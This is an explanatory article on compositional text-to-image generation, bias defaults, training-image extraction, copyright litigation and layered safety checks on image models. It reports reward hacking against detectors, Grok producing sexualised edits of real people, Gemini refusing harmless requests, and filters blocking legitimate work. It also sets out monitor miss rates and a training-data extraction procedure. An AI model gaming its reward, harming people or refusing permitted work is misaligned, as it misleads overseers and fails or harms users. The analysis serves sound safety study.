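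ATLAS comes in a 7-billion-parameter version based on Bagel and an 80-billion-parameter version based on HunyuanImage 3.0. When Liu, Zhang and colleagues trained the smaller version without the reasoning stage, its score for numbers fell from 83.4 to 62.3 out of 100, while its score for colours hardly changed. Without the boxes, the score for numbers fell to 61.1. Planning lengthens generation on the smaller model only from 87 to 99 seconds.

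But the plans are often wrong. On 500 difficult captions, a rule-based check scored the larger version's plans at 74% and the smaller version's at 49%. A user who notices a mistake can move a box before the drawing stage. In a test with the smaller version, the object appeared in its new place about 90% of the time.

On the same 500 captions, the larger version of ATLAS scored 91.2, compared with 69.4 for HunyuanImage 3.0 without the method. GPT-Image-1 scored 93.5 and Nano Banana Pro 95.3, so planning brought an open model close to the level of strong closed models, but not above it. The comparison may favour ATLAS because Qwen3-VL, which scored the pictures, also generated the layouts and reasoning used to train ATLAS.

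### Training on comparisons and scores

Further training can improve the model's own ability to compose, so generation takes no longer than before. One approach is preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of a better and a worse example. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) applied it to composition in *Compositional Text-to-Image Generation Via Region-aware Bimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, with a method called BiDPO. For example, a picture of a red ball and a blue cube might be paired with an edited version with the colours swapped. Each picture has its own caption, which is wrong for the other picture.

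Let $D(x, c)$ be how much the error of the network's noise estimate, for picture $x$ and caption $c$, has changed compared with a frozen copy of the original model. For a picture with its right caption $c^+$ and its wrong caption $c^-$, the loss is

$$L = -\ln \sigma\big(-k\,[D(x, c^+) - D(x, c^-)]\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}},$$

with a positive constant $k$. The loss falls as the right caption becomes more useful than the wrong one for removing noise. BiDPO adds up this loss for both pictures, and gives the regions that differ between them twice the weight of the rest. Yuksekgonul and colleagues had improved CLIP with swapped captions in much the same way.

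Other models built the training pairs automatically by detecting the objects in a picture, describing them and then editing the picture. Further training of SDXL on about 53,000 samples took 13 hours on four H100 processors and raised its GenEval score from 0.53 to 0.62. When the team compared captions for only one picture of each pair, the score fell to 0.04, probably because the model could lower the loss by getting worse with certain captions. In BiDPO, each of those captions is also the right one for another picture. When the team compared only pictures, the overall score stayed at 0.53, but the counting score fell from 0.42 to 0.15.

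Reinforcement learning uses a score directly. In its last training stage, ATLAS generates 16 pictures for each plan, scores them, and becomes more likely to produce pictures like those that beat the group's average. Part of the reward concerns numbers. If a region should contain $c$ objects and a detector finds $\hat{c}$, that region earns

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{|\hat{c} - c|}{\max(c, 1)}\right),$$

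so three balloons instead of four earn 0.75. Four other rewards cover the positions of objects, the match with the caption according to CLIP, the absence of extra objects outside the boxes, and image quality. This stage raised the smaller version's score by 2.6 points for numbers but only 0.2 for positions, far less than reasoning and planning did.

Such training can teach a model to raise its score without following captions better. With GenEval's detector as the reward, for instance, a model would score higher by making green hotdogs less green. ATLAS's reward for image quality guards against ugly pictures that satisfy a detector, but the combined scorers can still make mistakes.

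BiDPO's gains depended heavily on the test, even though it doesn't train on a benchmark's score. Its training data was built partly from 5,600 captions in T2I-CompBench's training set, and on that benchmark its score for colours rose from 58.9 to 79.4. On GenEval's captions with two coloured objects, its score rose only from 0.19 to 0.22. On GenEval 2, the estimated share of fully correct pictures rose from 9.1% to 10.9%, an improvement that a user with long captions would hardly notice.

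### Checking the picture and correcting it

Reranking keeps one picture and discards the rest, including those with a single small mistake. *Iterative Refinement Improves Compositional Image Generation* (Jaiswal, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that corrects such mistakes instead. A vision-language model scores each picture and chooses whether to stop, edit it further, go back to the previous version or start again. It also writes the instruction for the next step. For a caption about a lively flamingo dancing in a rainforest, an instruction to make the bird more "animated" produced a cartoon. The model then returned to the earlier picture and wrote an instruction to spread the bird's wings.

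They compared this with generating the same number of pictures independently and picking the best. On captions that combined seven concepts, the share of fully correct results rose from 49.6% to 66.5% for Qwen-Image, from 55.4% to 63.7% for Nano Banana and from 51.3% to 61.9% for GPT-Image-1. A different model from the one inside the loop graded the results, which reduces the risk that the pictures improved only by the standards of the loop's own judge. People preferred the refined picture 58.7% of the time. Scores for colours and textures barely changed, probably because these models already handled them well.

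Tests with Qwen-Image on captions with five to seven concepts show why independent attempts are inefficient:

| Calls to the image model | Independent pictures | Successive corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| 4 | 41.1% | 48.4% |
| 16 | 52.1% | 69.2% |

If every attempt had a 32.3% chance of success, whatever the caption, at least one of 16 would succeed 99.8% of the time. The actual rate was 52.1%, so either the model repeatedly fails on some captions or the checker often picks the wrong picture. Corrections help with captions the model repeatedly fails because it doesn't have to get everything right at once. But they use a lot of compute, since 16 calls to the image model only about double the success rate.

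On another sample of captions, replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini Pro as the checker raised the success rate from 69.7% to 74.0%, while using a smaller open model lowered it to 66.3%.

The rule for choosing the final picture can work against the caption too. *COMFYCLAW* (2026) describes an agent that adjusts an image-generation workflow until the result is good enough or it runs out of rounds, then keeps the picture with the highest score

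$$r = 0.6 \cdot \frac{\text{requirements met}}{\text{all requirements}} + 0.4 \cdot \frac{\text{quality}}{10}.$$

A picture that meets all five requirements with a quality of 5 scores 0.80. One that misses a requirement but has a quality of 9 scores 0.84, so the agent would keep the wrong picture.

### What strong models still gain

Attention guidance can help much less on a better model. Yamaki and colleagues also ran Attend-and-Excite on both of their models, and it raised the colour score from 0.379 to 0.576 on Stable Diffusion but only from 0.680 to 0.690 on Sana. Sana, with 0.6 billion parameters, is itself far weaker than the strongest models of 2026. Outsiders can't try Attend-and-Excite on GPT Image or Nano Banana because it needs access to the network's attention maps. The evidence for BiDPO comes from SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which are also old by now.

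Written reasoning also helps a larger model less. It raised the scores Qwen3-VL gave ATLAS's layout plans by an average of 17.6 points for the smaller version and 5.6 for the larger one.

Prompt rewriting and refinement need only the caption and the finished picture, so they also work with closed models. Rewriting more than doubled GPT-Image-2.5's overall score on GenOlympiad. The newest model that Jaiswal and colleagues tested with refinement was GPT-Image-1.5. It had to remove the objects from each cluttered scene one by one without disturbing the rest. It completed 43 of 56 scenes with feedback after each attempt, and 36 when the program instead picked the best of four attempts at each step. In one scene, the model removed a ladder but left its shadow on the wall, and the feedback led to a new instruction to remove both.

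## What the model adds when the caption is silent: stereotypes, memorised images and styles

Checking a picture against its caption can't show whether the details the caption left out are right. A painting of a capybara at sunrise may need a shadow, and in 2021 OpenAI found that DALL-E could often "fill in the blanks" in this way. The model learned from its training data that things in low sunlight have shadows, which is nearly always true. But a picture of "a doctor" has to show someone of a particular sex, age and skin colour, in a particular kind of room, and the model fills in these details from its training data too.

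### How a default arises

Let $s$ be something the caption $c$ doesn't mention, such as the doctor's sex. The model's distribution over images $x$ is then a mixture:

$$p(x \mid c) = \sum_s p(s \mid c)\, p(x \mid c, s)$$

If most of the pictures captioned "doctor" show men, $p(\text{man} \mid \text{doctor})$ will be high and so will the share of men in the results. Caption writers make this worse by leaving out whatever they regard as normal. They seldom write "white male doctor", just as they seldom write "red strawberry". This can produce stereotypes, and it can also make one group the default, so that other groups appear only when the prompt names them.

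A model can also exaggerate its training data. In 2023 Bianchi and colleagues reported that Stable Diffusion amplified racial and gender disparities between occupations. One possible reason is guidance, which pushes a picture towards its caption. In idealised form, guidance with scale $s_g$ samples an image $x$ for a caption $c$ in proportion to $p(x)\,p(c \mid x)^{s_g}$. Suppose 70% of the training pictures of doctors show men, while pictures of people in general are evenly split. A picture of a man is 7/3 times as likely to have the caption "doctor" as a picture of a woman. At a scale of 3, the ratio becomes $(7/3)^3 \approx 12.7$, so 93% of the generated doctors are men, compared with 70% in the training data. Real samplers follow this formula only roughly.

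### DALL-E 3 and GPT-4o compared

In its addendum on GPT-4o's image generator, OpenAI published figures for captions that leave such things open, like "a happy person" or "a doctor". An automated test classified the people in the pictures. It ran each prompt 20 times to see whether the results ever varied. These are the results for prompts about one person:

| Measure | DALL-E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
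| Male | 86% | 79% |
| White | 90% | 67% |
| Black | 0% | 19% |
| East Asian | 7% | 2% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% |
| Very dark skin | 0% | 0% |
| Prompts that gave more than one sex in 20 runs | 35% | 46% |
| Prompts that gave more than one race in 20 runs | 52% | 85% |

GPT-4o's pictures are more varied on most of these measures, but the share of East Asians fell from 7% to 2%. About a fifth of the world's people live in East Asia. The test classified nobody in either model's pictures as Southeast Asian.

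For 54% of the prompts, all 20 of GPT-4o's pictures showed the same sex. If every prompt had produced a man 79% of the time, fewer than 1% of prompts would have given such a uniform set. OpenAI also reported an entropy score of 0.27, on a scale from 0 for a completely one-sided distribution to 1 for an even one. A prompt with a 79–21 split would score 0.74. Most prompts therefore have a strong default, and much of the overall variety comes from different prompts having different defaults.

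Prompts for groups, such as "three construction workers", gave a more even 56% men and 44% women. OpenAI doesn't claim that any particular balance is correct. A realistic picture of a doctor could reflect the profession worldwide, in the user's country or in some ideal future, and the balance would differ between them. OpenAI eventually aims to adapt such pictures to the user's location. Neither OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for Images 2.0 nor its system card for version 2.5 includes demographic figures, so it is unclear whether the newer models have improved.

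### Correcting the default, and Gemini's failure

A developer can change the default without retraining the image model by having a language model add the missing attribute to the prompt. "A doctor" might become "a female South Asian doctor" on one occasion and "a white male doctor" on the next. In the formula above, this replaces the learned $p(s \mid c)$ with a distribution $r(s \mid c)$ that the developer chooses:

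$$p'(x \mid c) = \sum_s r(s \mid c)\, p(x \mid c, s)$$

Choosing $r$ is difficult because it has to depend on the caption. "A doctor" could be any of a wide range of people, but "a German soldier in 1943" and "the American founding fathers" largely determine who should be in the picture, even though they don't mention race.

In February 2024, users found that Google's Gemini drew Black and Asian people in German Second World War uniforms and American founding fathers of several races. Google suspended Gemini's generation of images of people, explaining that it had tuned the model to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Gemini had also become too cautious and was refusing harmless requests. Google didn't describe the mechanism in detail, but outside observers suspected that the system was adding ethnic terms to prompts.

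OpenAI's addendum includes a test for this kind of error, with prompts such as "The founding fathers". DALL-E 3 drew people with the expected attributes 92% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 97% of the time. A model that always drew white men could do well on some of these prompts, so the score means little without the diversity figures. GPT-4o did better than DALL-E 3 on both measures, which suggests that it didn't just reduce one error by increasing the other. If a user specifies attributes, OpenAI wants the model to follow the request even when the result is historically inaccurate.

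### Extracting a training image

Sometimes a model fills in the blanks with an entire picture from its training data. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, recovered such pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which had trained on 160 million images:

1. They used CLIP vectors to find near duplicates in the training data, and selected the 350,000 most duplicated examples.
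2. They generated 500 pictures from the caption of each one, 175 million in all.
3. They compared the 500 pictures for each caption with one another. Different starting noise normally gives different pictures, so they flagged any caption for which at least ten were nearly identical.
4. They compared the flagged pictures with the training images.

For the last step, a picture $\hat{x}$ counted as a copy of a training image $x$ if

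$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} (x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2} \le 0.15,$$

where $d$ is the number of colour values, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In step 3 they divided each picture into 16 tiles and used the tile that differed most, because otherwise two unrelated pictures with the same grey background could pass as identical.

They found 94 copies by this definition and 109 when they included near copies identified by eye. That is about one for every 3,200 captions, among captions chosen because copying was likely. Of the copies, 58% were photographs of a recognisable person, and most of the rest were products, logos and posters. The count is conservative. For example, the model drew a recognisable Barack Obama when asked for a photograph of him, but the picture didn't count because it didn't closely match any training image.

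Most of the copied images had at least 100 near duplicates in the training data. Each copy counts towards the training loss, so exactly reproducing an image that appears 100 times reduces the loss far more than reproducing one that appears once. Even so, 100 copies make up less than one in a million of the training examples. Nasr and colleagues caution that their results overstate how much duplication matters, because their search targeted duplicated images.

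A model can reproduce a training image even if it has no duplicates in the dataset. When the researchers tested Google's Imagen on the 500 training images least like the others, it reproduced three, each of which occurred only once. The same method found none among 10,000 such images for Stable Diffusion. The researchers attribute the difference to Imagen's larger network, longer training and smaller dataset.

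Their other comparison of the two models is less convincing. Imagen reproduced 23 of its 1,000 most duplicated training images, which they call a much higher rate than Stable Diffusion's. But Stable Diffusion's 109 copies came from a test of its 350,000 most duplicated images, most of which have fewer duplicates than the top 1,000. If all 109 came from Stable Diffusion's top 1,000, its rate there would be 10.9%, above Imagen's 2.3%.

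To study memorisation under controlled conditions, they also trained 16 small models, each on half of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny labelled photographs. They found copies of 1,280 training images, or 2.5% of the collection, among about a million generated pictures. As a model's FID improved during training, it also became easier to tell which images it had trained on. Better models may therefore reveal more about their training images, although longer training could explain both changes.

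### What deduplication leaves behind

*Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey of safety in diffusion models, reports that removing duplicate images before training reduces memorisation, and that extraction from Stable Diffusion succeeds more often for images with more duplicates.

Deduplicating the training data doesn't eliminate memorisation. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, extracted training images from Stable Diffusion 2.0, DeepFloyd IF and Midjourney v4 with far less computation than earlier attacks. He describes "template verbatims", pictures that reproduce most of a training image but change part of it. A program that compares whole pictures can miss these copies unless it masks the part that varies. Deduplication presumably has the same difficulty, since two product photographs with the same layout but different colours may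 not register as duplicates.

Fine-tuned models are a separate risk. Many people train an open model further on a few pictures of a person or an artist's work and share the result online. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a way to recover training pictures from such models. Removing duplicates would help little, because fine-tuning uses each of the few pictures many times.

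Outsiders can't measure the risk well for commercial models. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that most extraction methods depend on known captions, access to the training images or similar help. Nobody outside OpenAI has these for GPT Image, so a failed attempt to extract pictures from it would be weak evidence that it has memorised none.

### Copying a picture, imitating a style

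A model reproduces a memorised picture from one training image and its duplicates, but it learns a style from features that many different pictures share, such as the outlines, colours and faces in a studio's films. It can then apply that style to subjects the studio never drew, which is an ordinary case of combining familiar parts in a new way. Deduplication can't prevent style imitation, because the pictures the model learns a style from are not duplicates of one another.

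The best-known example followed the release of GPT-4o's image generator in March 2025. Users uploaded family photographs and internet memes and had ChatGPT redraw them in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio. OpenAI later reported that over 130 million users had made more than 700 million images of all kinds in the first week. A redrawn family photograph keeps its people and poses and need not closely resemble any frame of a Ghibli film, so it would not count as a copy under Nasr and colleagues' definition.

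Many artists still objected, including the animator Alex Hirsch, who criticised OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for profiting from the studio's work. They objected to the use of the films in training and to competition from the generated images, and neither objection depends on any single picture being a copy. OpenAI had chosen to refuse requests for images in the style of a living artist, but users could evidently still name a studio, even one whose style is closely associated with a living director, Hayao Miyazaki.

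Copyright generally protects particular works and not styles. But a new picture of a Ghibli character can infringe copyright even if it matches no frame of a film, because the character's design is protected. A test that searches only for near-identical images would miss such a picture.

### The American copyright cases

American courts have to decide whether training on copyrighted pictures is fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. They consider, among other things, whether the copying serves a new purpose and whether it harms the market for the originals. They have not yet ruled on this question in any of the main cases over image models.

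The defendants' arguments are clearest in a suit by EVOX, which licenses photographs of cars. EVOX says that about 104,000 of its photographs were in the LAION datasets used to train Stability AI's model, Stable Diffusion. Stability AI replied in October 2026 that training a general-purpose model on them was fair use, according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026). It also argues that EVOX sued too late, that users, not Stability AI, generate the pictures, and that EVOX is trying to protect a "look" of white backgrounds, camera height and lighting. The last argument relies on the distinction between style and copy, and could defeat a claim about the outputs but not one about copying the photographs for training. The court has scheduled a hearing for January 11, 2027.

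Rights holders answer that training has no transformative purpose, and that unlicensed training deprives rights holders of income because developers could have bought licences. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, makes both arguments in a brief against OpenAI, though the case isn't about image models. The licensing argument is partly circular, because training data needs a licence only if training on it isn't fair use. But if companies already pay for such data, the lost income is more than hypothetical.

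Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are suing Midjourney, mainly over pictures of their characters. Midjourney has filed a motion to dismiss the claim that it contributes to infringement by its users, citing a March 2026 Supreme Court decision that limited such liability for internet providers. According to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*, the studios reply that the decision still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement. The motion was still pending in October.

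The studios may soon have better evidence about memorisation than researchers do. An order from September 2026 requires Midjourney to give the studios' lawyers and experts a complete copy of the images, videos and captions it used to train versions 4 to 8, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). The experts could then search that copy for the sources of particular outputs.

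The oldest of these cases is a class action that artists filed in January 2023 against Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that the hearing is now set for September 29, 2027. There is no trial date.

### Does a model contain its training images?

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London but dropped its main claims before the ruling. According to SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*, it dropped the training claim because it couldn't tie the training to the UK, and it dropped the claim about outputs after Stability blocked the prompts concerned. On copyright, that left the English court to rule on the narrower question of whether Stable Diffusion itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into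 the country.

In November 2025 the judge decided that it was not, because the model's weights don't store Getty's pictures. The judge called the weights "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training (quoted in Wiggin, 2025). Getty did win a narrow trade mark claim over early versions of the model.

The ruling is sound as a description of most training images. The version that Nasr and colleagues tested has 890 million parameters for 160 million images. That is fewer than six parameters per image, far too few to store them all. But the model could reproduce about a hundred pictures almost exactly, so its weights must hold enough information to reconstruct those. The court didn't have to resolve this because both sides agreed that the weights store no visual information from the training images, as Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains. A claimant who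 could extract its own pictures from a model would have a stronger case.

Getty now argues that an "infringing copy" need not contain a copy. A judge allowed the appeal in December 2025 because the point has "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (Tobitt, 2025, *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is 'damp squib'*). The case reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026. Getty is also suing in California, where it can still challenge the training directly because it says the training took place in the United States.

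## Deceptive and abusive images, and the safeguards against them

A text-to-image model can draw a politician in handcuffs, just as it can draw a teapot on a mountain, even if it saw the parts only separately in training. The training objective does not distinguish harmful combinations from harmless ones. OpenAI acknowledges that, without safeguards, the greater realism of Images 2.5 could allow more convincing deepfakes, which are fabricated pictures of real people, places or events.

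GPT-4o's image generator can transform uploaded pictures, so a user can upload one photograph of a classmate or colleague to supply a face that the training data may never have contained. According to OpenAI, Images 2.5 is better at keeping the subject of an uploaded photograph recognisable. Most users want that for harmless reasons, but it also makes fakes more convincing.

### Filtering the training data by component

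Deleting harmful pictures before training may not stop a model from producing similar ones, because it may be able to combine parts it learned from other pictures. Suppose a model has learned 1,000 faces and 1,000 scenes, which make a million combinations. Deleting every picture of one face in one scene removes only that combination and leaves the face and the scene elsewhere in the data. The experiments with held-out combinations suggest that the model may well be able to draw the missing combination anyway. Deleting the scene altogether affects 1,000 combinations, and deleting all pictures of people affects the whole million.

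In 2021, Nichol and colleagues at OpenAI kept the full GLIDE model private and released a smaller one, trained on data from which they had removed all images of people, along with violent objects and hate symbols. Removing the images of people left the smaller model poorly equipped to fake them, but also of little use to anyone who wants a picture with people in it.

For DALL-E 2, OpenAI removed sexual and violent images from the training data but kept images of people. It set its filters to discard doubtful images as well, reasoning that adding something to a model later is easier than removing it. The filters also cut the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% but "man" by only 6%, probably because more of the sexual images showed women. OpenAI then weighted the remaining images differently in training to restore the balance.

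Child abuse material is the clearest example of why developers have to consider the individual concepts a model can combine. In child-safety principles adopted in 2024, OpenAI and other developers warned that some models can produce such material by combining concepts from images that are not themselves abuse material, an ability the principles call compositional generalisation. Developers therefore need to remove known abuse images from the training data, but doing so is not enough to prevent models from producing new ones.

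For Images 2.5, OpenAI says it filters its training data to reduce personal information and uses classifiers to prevent or reduce the use of harmful material, including sexual content involving minors. It doesn't say how much the filters removed. A general-purpose image model needs faces, bodies, uniforms and official-looking documents for ordinary requests, so most elements of a harmful picture have to stay in the data, and later safeguards have to deal with harmful combinations of them.

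### Documented harms in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI counted more than 3 billion images a week in September 2026 and 4 billion in November. The Next Web's *OpenAI now supplies the image models inside Adobe’s creative studio* notes that nobody has independently audited the company's figure. Even if only a very small fraction of these images were harmful, there would still be a large number of harmful images.

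The best-documented case of abuse involved Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. From late December 2025, users of the social network X replied to photographs of women by asking Grok to undress them or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 of Grok's images that it had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children.

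The estimate depends on a broad definition of "sexualised", which included people in swimwear. The group also didn't check how many pictures showed real people who had not consented. If even a small share did, there would be tens of thousands of victims or more. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and the EU opened investigations. In mid-January X announced measures to stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes. The episode was easy to measure because the pictures were public, but outsiders can't sample what people make in private chats or on their own computers.

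The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects reports from American companies, received over a million reports of child abuse material connected with AI in 2025, compared with 67,000 in 2024. Most came from Amazon, which had found known abuse images while screening data for AI training, so the total is a poor measure of how much new material people generated. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity whose analysts examine the material themselves, confirmed 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before. This is stronger evidence of growth, but only for video.

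Political fakes can spread quickly when real pictures are scarce. After American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, a fake picture of him between two American agents circulated before any authentic photograph was available. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, counted 14.1 million views on X in two days for seven misleading pictures and videos of the operation. Not all seven were AI-generated, as they included old footage with false descriptions.

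Forged documents depend on legible text, another ability that developers worked hard to improve. Soon after GPT-4o's image generator appeared in March 2025, users showed that it could make realistic restaurant receipts. AppZen, which sells software for checking expenses, told the Financial Times that AI-generated receipts made up about 14% of the fraudulent documents it saw that September, up from none a year earlier. AppZen profits from concern about fraud, and its figure covers only the forgeries it detected. The figure is still plausible, because faking a receipt used to require some skill with editing software.

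### From prompt to finished picture

After data filtering, OpenAI describes three kinds of checks on each request to Images 2.5:

1. Before the request reaches the image model, a language model judges whether it breaks OpenAI's policies. If so, the system refuses.
2. A second model, which can reason about both text and pictures, checks everything that goes into the generator. It considers an uploaded photograph together with the instruction, since a change of clothes may be harmless in a fashion catalogue and abusive for a photograph of a classmate.
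3. The same monitor examines the finished picture and can block it before the user sees it.

Checking the generated picture matters because a harmless-sounding prompt can produce a harmful image. The model fills in whatever the prompt leaves open, and the user may have been vague on purpose. Checking the prompt is also useful because it can reveal what the picture doesn't show, such as a stated plan to deceive someone.

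In its tests of Images 2.0, OpenAI measured how much each check contributes. It gave the model prompts written to produce forbidden images, let it generate the pictures, and had a grading model judge them. A picture counted as a violation if that was the consensus of ten judgments. OpenAI then worked out which violations each check would have caught.

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
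| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Violations caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Violations caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Violations caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Violations missed | 27 | 58 |
| Missed, as a share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

Two checks help most when they fail on different pictures. In instant mode, the image check missed 87 of the 685 violations and the prompt check missed 156. If their mistakes were independent, they would both miss

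$$685 \times \frac{87}{685} \times \frac{156}{685} \approx 20$$

pictures. They both missed 27, so some violations are hard for both. The prompt check still caught 60 violations that the image check had missed, far more than the 27 that got past both.

Thinking mode produced far fewer forbidden pictures, because OpenAI had trained it to turn a harmful request into a harmless picture. But the checks caught a smaller share of the violations that remained, presumably because these were subtler and harder for both the reasoning model and the filters to recognise. So the share of all pictures that slipped through was almost the same in both modes.

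### What 1.09% means

OpenAI tested Images 2.5 in a similar way and compared it with Images 2.0 on the same prompts. The Sunburst model showed an unsafe picture for 1.09% of the prompts and the faster Flare model for 1.41%, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. The table gives the results for Sunburst and, in the last column, Images 2.0.

| Prompts about | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Unsafe picture shown, Images 2.0 |
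|---|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.64% |
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 2.07% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
| Politics | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 1.06% |
| Wrongdoing, violent or not | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 2.45% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 2.08% |

The model usually produced harmless images for political prompts but seldom did for sexual ones, where blocking provided nearly all the protection.

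The improvement over Images 2.0 is less certain than it looks in the table. OpenAI notes that none of the differences in unsafe pictures is statistically significant, and some probably amount to only one or two pictures. OpenAI gives no sample sizes, but the percentages for extremism fit a set of 39 prompts, which would make the drop from 2.56% to zero a single picture. The percentages for sexual content fit 193 prompts, with one unsafe picture from the new model and four from Images 2.0. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which counts only the prompts on which one model failed and the other didn't. In the case most favourable to the new model, there were three such prompts for sexual content, all in its favour, and chance alone would produce a split that lopsided a quarter of the time.

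OpenAI's table has no separate row for fakes of real people. OpenAI puts "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" under "Other", together with religious satire and attempts to trick the safeguards. The table therefore can't show how well Images 2.5 would resist the kind of request that Grok received in large numbers.

The choice of prompts also greatly affects the result. Images 2.0 showed unsafe pictures for 0.87% of prompts in its own system card and 1.64% in the later comparison. The product was the same, so the difference must come from the prompts, the grading or the settings. A lower percentage in one system card than in another is therefore poor evidence that a model is safer.

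These rates also don't measure how often unsafe images appear in normal use. OpenAI designed every prompt to elicit a violation, and few real requests are like that. If one in 10,000 of the 4 billion weekly images came from such an attempt, and 1.09% of those attempts succeeded, about 4,400 unsafe images would reach users each week. The one-in-10,000 figure is hypothetical, and the real share could be much higher or lower.

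A fixed set of prompts also leaves out persistence. People do find ways round filters, and someone whose request fails can change it and try again. If each attempt had an independent 1.09% chance of success, 20 attempts would succeed at least once with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.0109)^{20} \approx 0.20.$$

Real attempts are not independent, and the chance of success may be higher for someone who learns from each refusal and will be lower for someone whose idea is hopeless. Either way, it helps to look for patterns across an account's requests as well as judging each one alone. OpenAI has expanded its after-the-fact monitoring and in some cases suspends accounts that repeatedly seek help with biological weapons.

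The biological risk comes from text inside pictures. For Images 2.0, OpenAI had a bioweapons expert examine generated infographics on dangerous substances. The expert found that a few were accurate enough that they might help a novice. In response, OpenAI wrote a version of its biological-risk policy for images, and its monitor applies that policy to inputs and outputs. Version 2.5 scored below OpenAI's "High" risk threshold in biology, but the company kept the precautions.

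OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also lists a system card for Images 2.6, which covers the model's capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and provenance.

### Detecting child abuse material

Checks on uploads have long relied on hash matching, in which a program reduces a picture to a short code, the hash, and compares it with the hashes of known abuse images. OpenAI uses this method with material flagged by its own staff or by Thorn, a child-safety organisation. Hash matching will miss a newly generated picture because its hash isn't yet on file. For new material, OpenAI has used a Thorn classifier that estimates from a picture's content whether it shows abuse.

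In November 2026 OpenAI released its own classifier for detecting child sexual abuse material, announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. Vetted organisations can use it for free. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that NCMEC helped to train and evaluate it, and that it is the first widely available classifier with a separate signal for pictures that may be AI-generated. Investigators need that information because a real photograph may show a child who is still in danger.

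OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user uploads than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive images. With about as many abusive images among 52% as many flags, each flag is $1/0.52 \approx 1.9$ times as likely to be right, which matches the company's statement that the likelihood roughly doubled. Reviewers therefore see far fewer innocent pictures. The comparison doesn't show how many abusive images both tools miss.

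Results from the classifier's first outside users can't be ranked against one another because they measure different kinds of error. Reviewers at fal, a company that hosts image models, confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations. The first two figures concern false alarms, and the third concerns misses.

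OpenAI also published a model card detailing the evaluation. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, call this a rare step in a field where platforms have relied on a few opaque classifiers. Without evaluation figures, a platform can't judge how many human reviewers it needs or how far to trust a flag.

ChatGPT now responds to attempts to find abuse material by warning the user and offering specialist help. It also removes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours. Repeated attempts can lead to longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities.

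### What filters block by mistake

Filters also stop legitimate work, and the reason is partly arithmetic. Suppose one request in 1,000 is abusive, and a filter catches 96% of those but also blocks 1% of the harmless ones. The share of blocked requests that are really abusive is

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.96}{0.001 \times 0.96 + 0.999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.09,$$

so ten of every eleven blocked requests would be harmless. Those rates are made up, but any filter for a rare offence has this problem unless it almost never blocks harmless requests.

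Such filters interfered even with Fu and colleagues' test of DALL-E 3 and Alexander's bet on Imagen. They can also hinder a journalist illustrating a war report, a nurse making a leaflet about breast cancer or a cartoonist mocking a president, who all need pictures that resemble forbidden ones.

OpenAI conceded some of this in March 2025. With GPT-4o it moved from refusing whole subjects to trying to prevent specific harms, and began to allow pictures of adult public figures, who could opt out. Its addendum on that generator also reported how well the safeguards avoided refusing harmless requests. The tests in the system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 use only prompts meant to produce something forbidden. A system that refused everything would get a perfect score, so these tests can't show whether the safeguards strike the right balance between blocking harmful images and allowing harmless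 ones.

Filtering the training data can also make a model worse. Stability AI filtered the data for Stable Diffusion 2.0 so strictly that it removed many harmless pictures of people, and users complained that the model drew people badly. The company loosened the filter for version 2.1 a few weeks later.

### Marks that identify a generated picture

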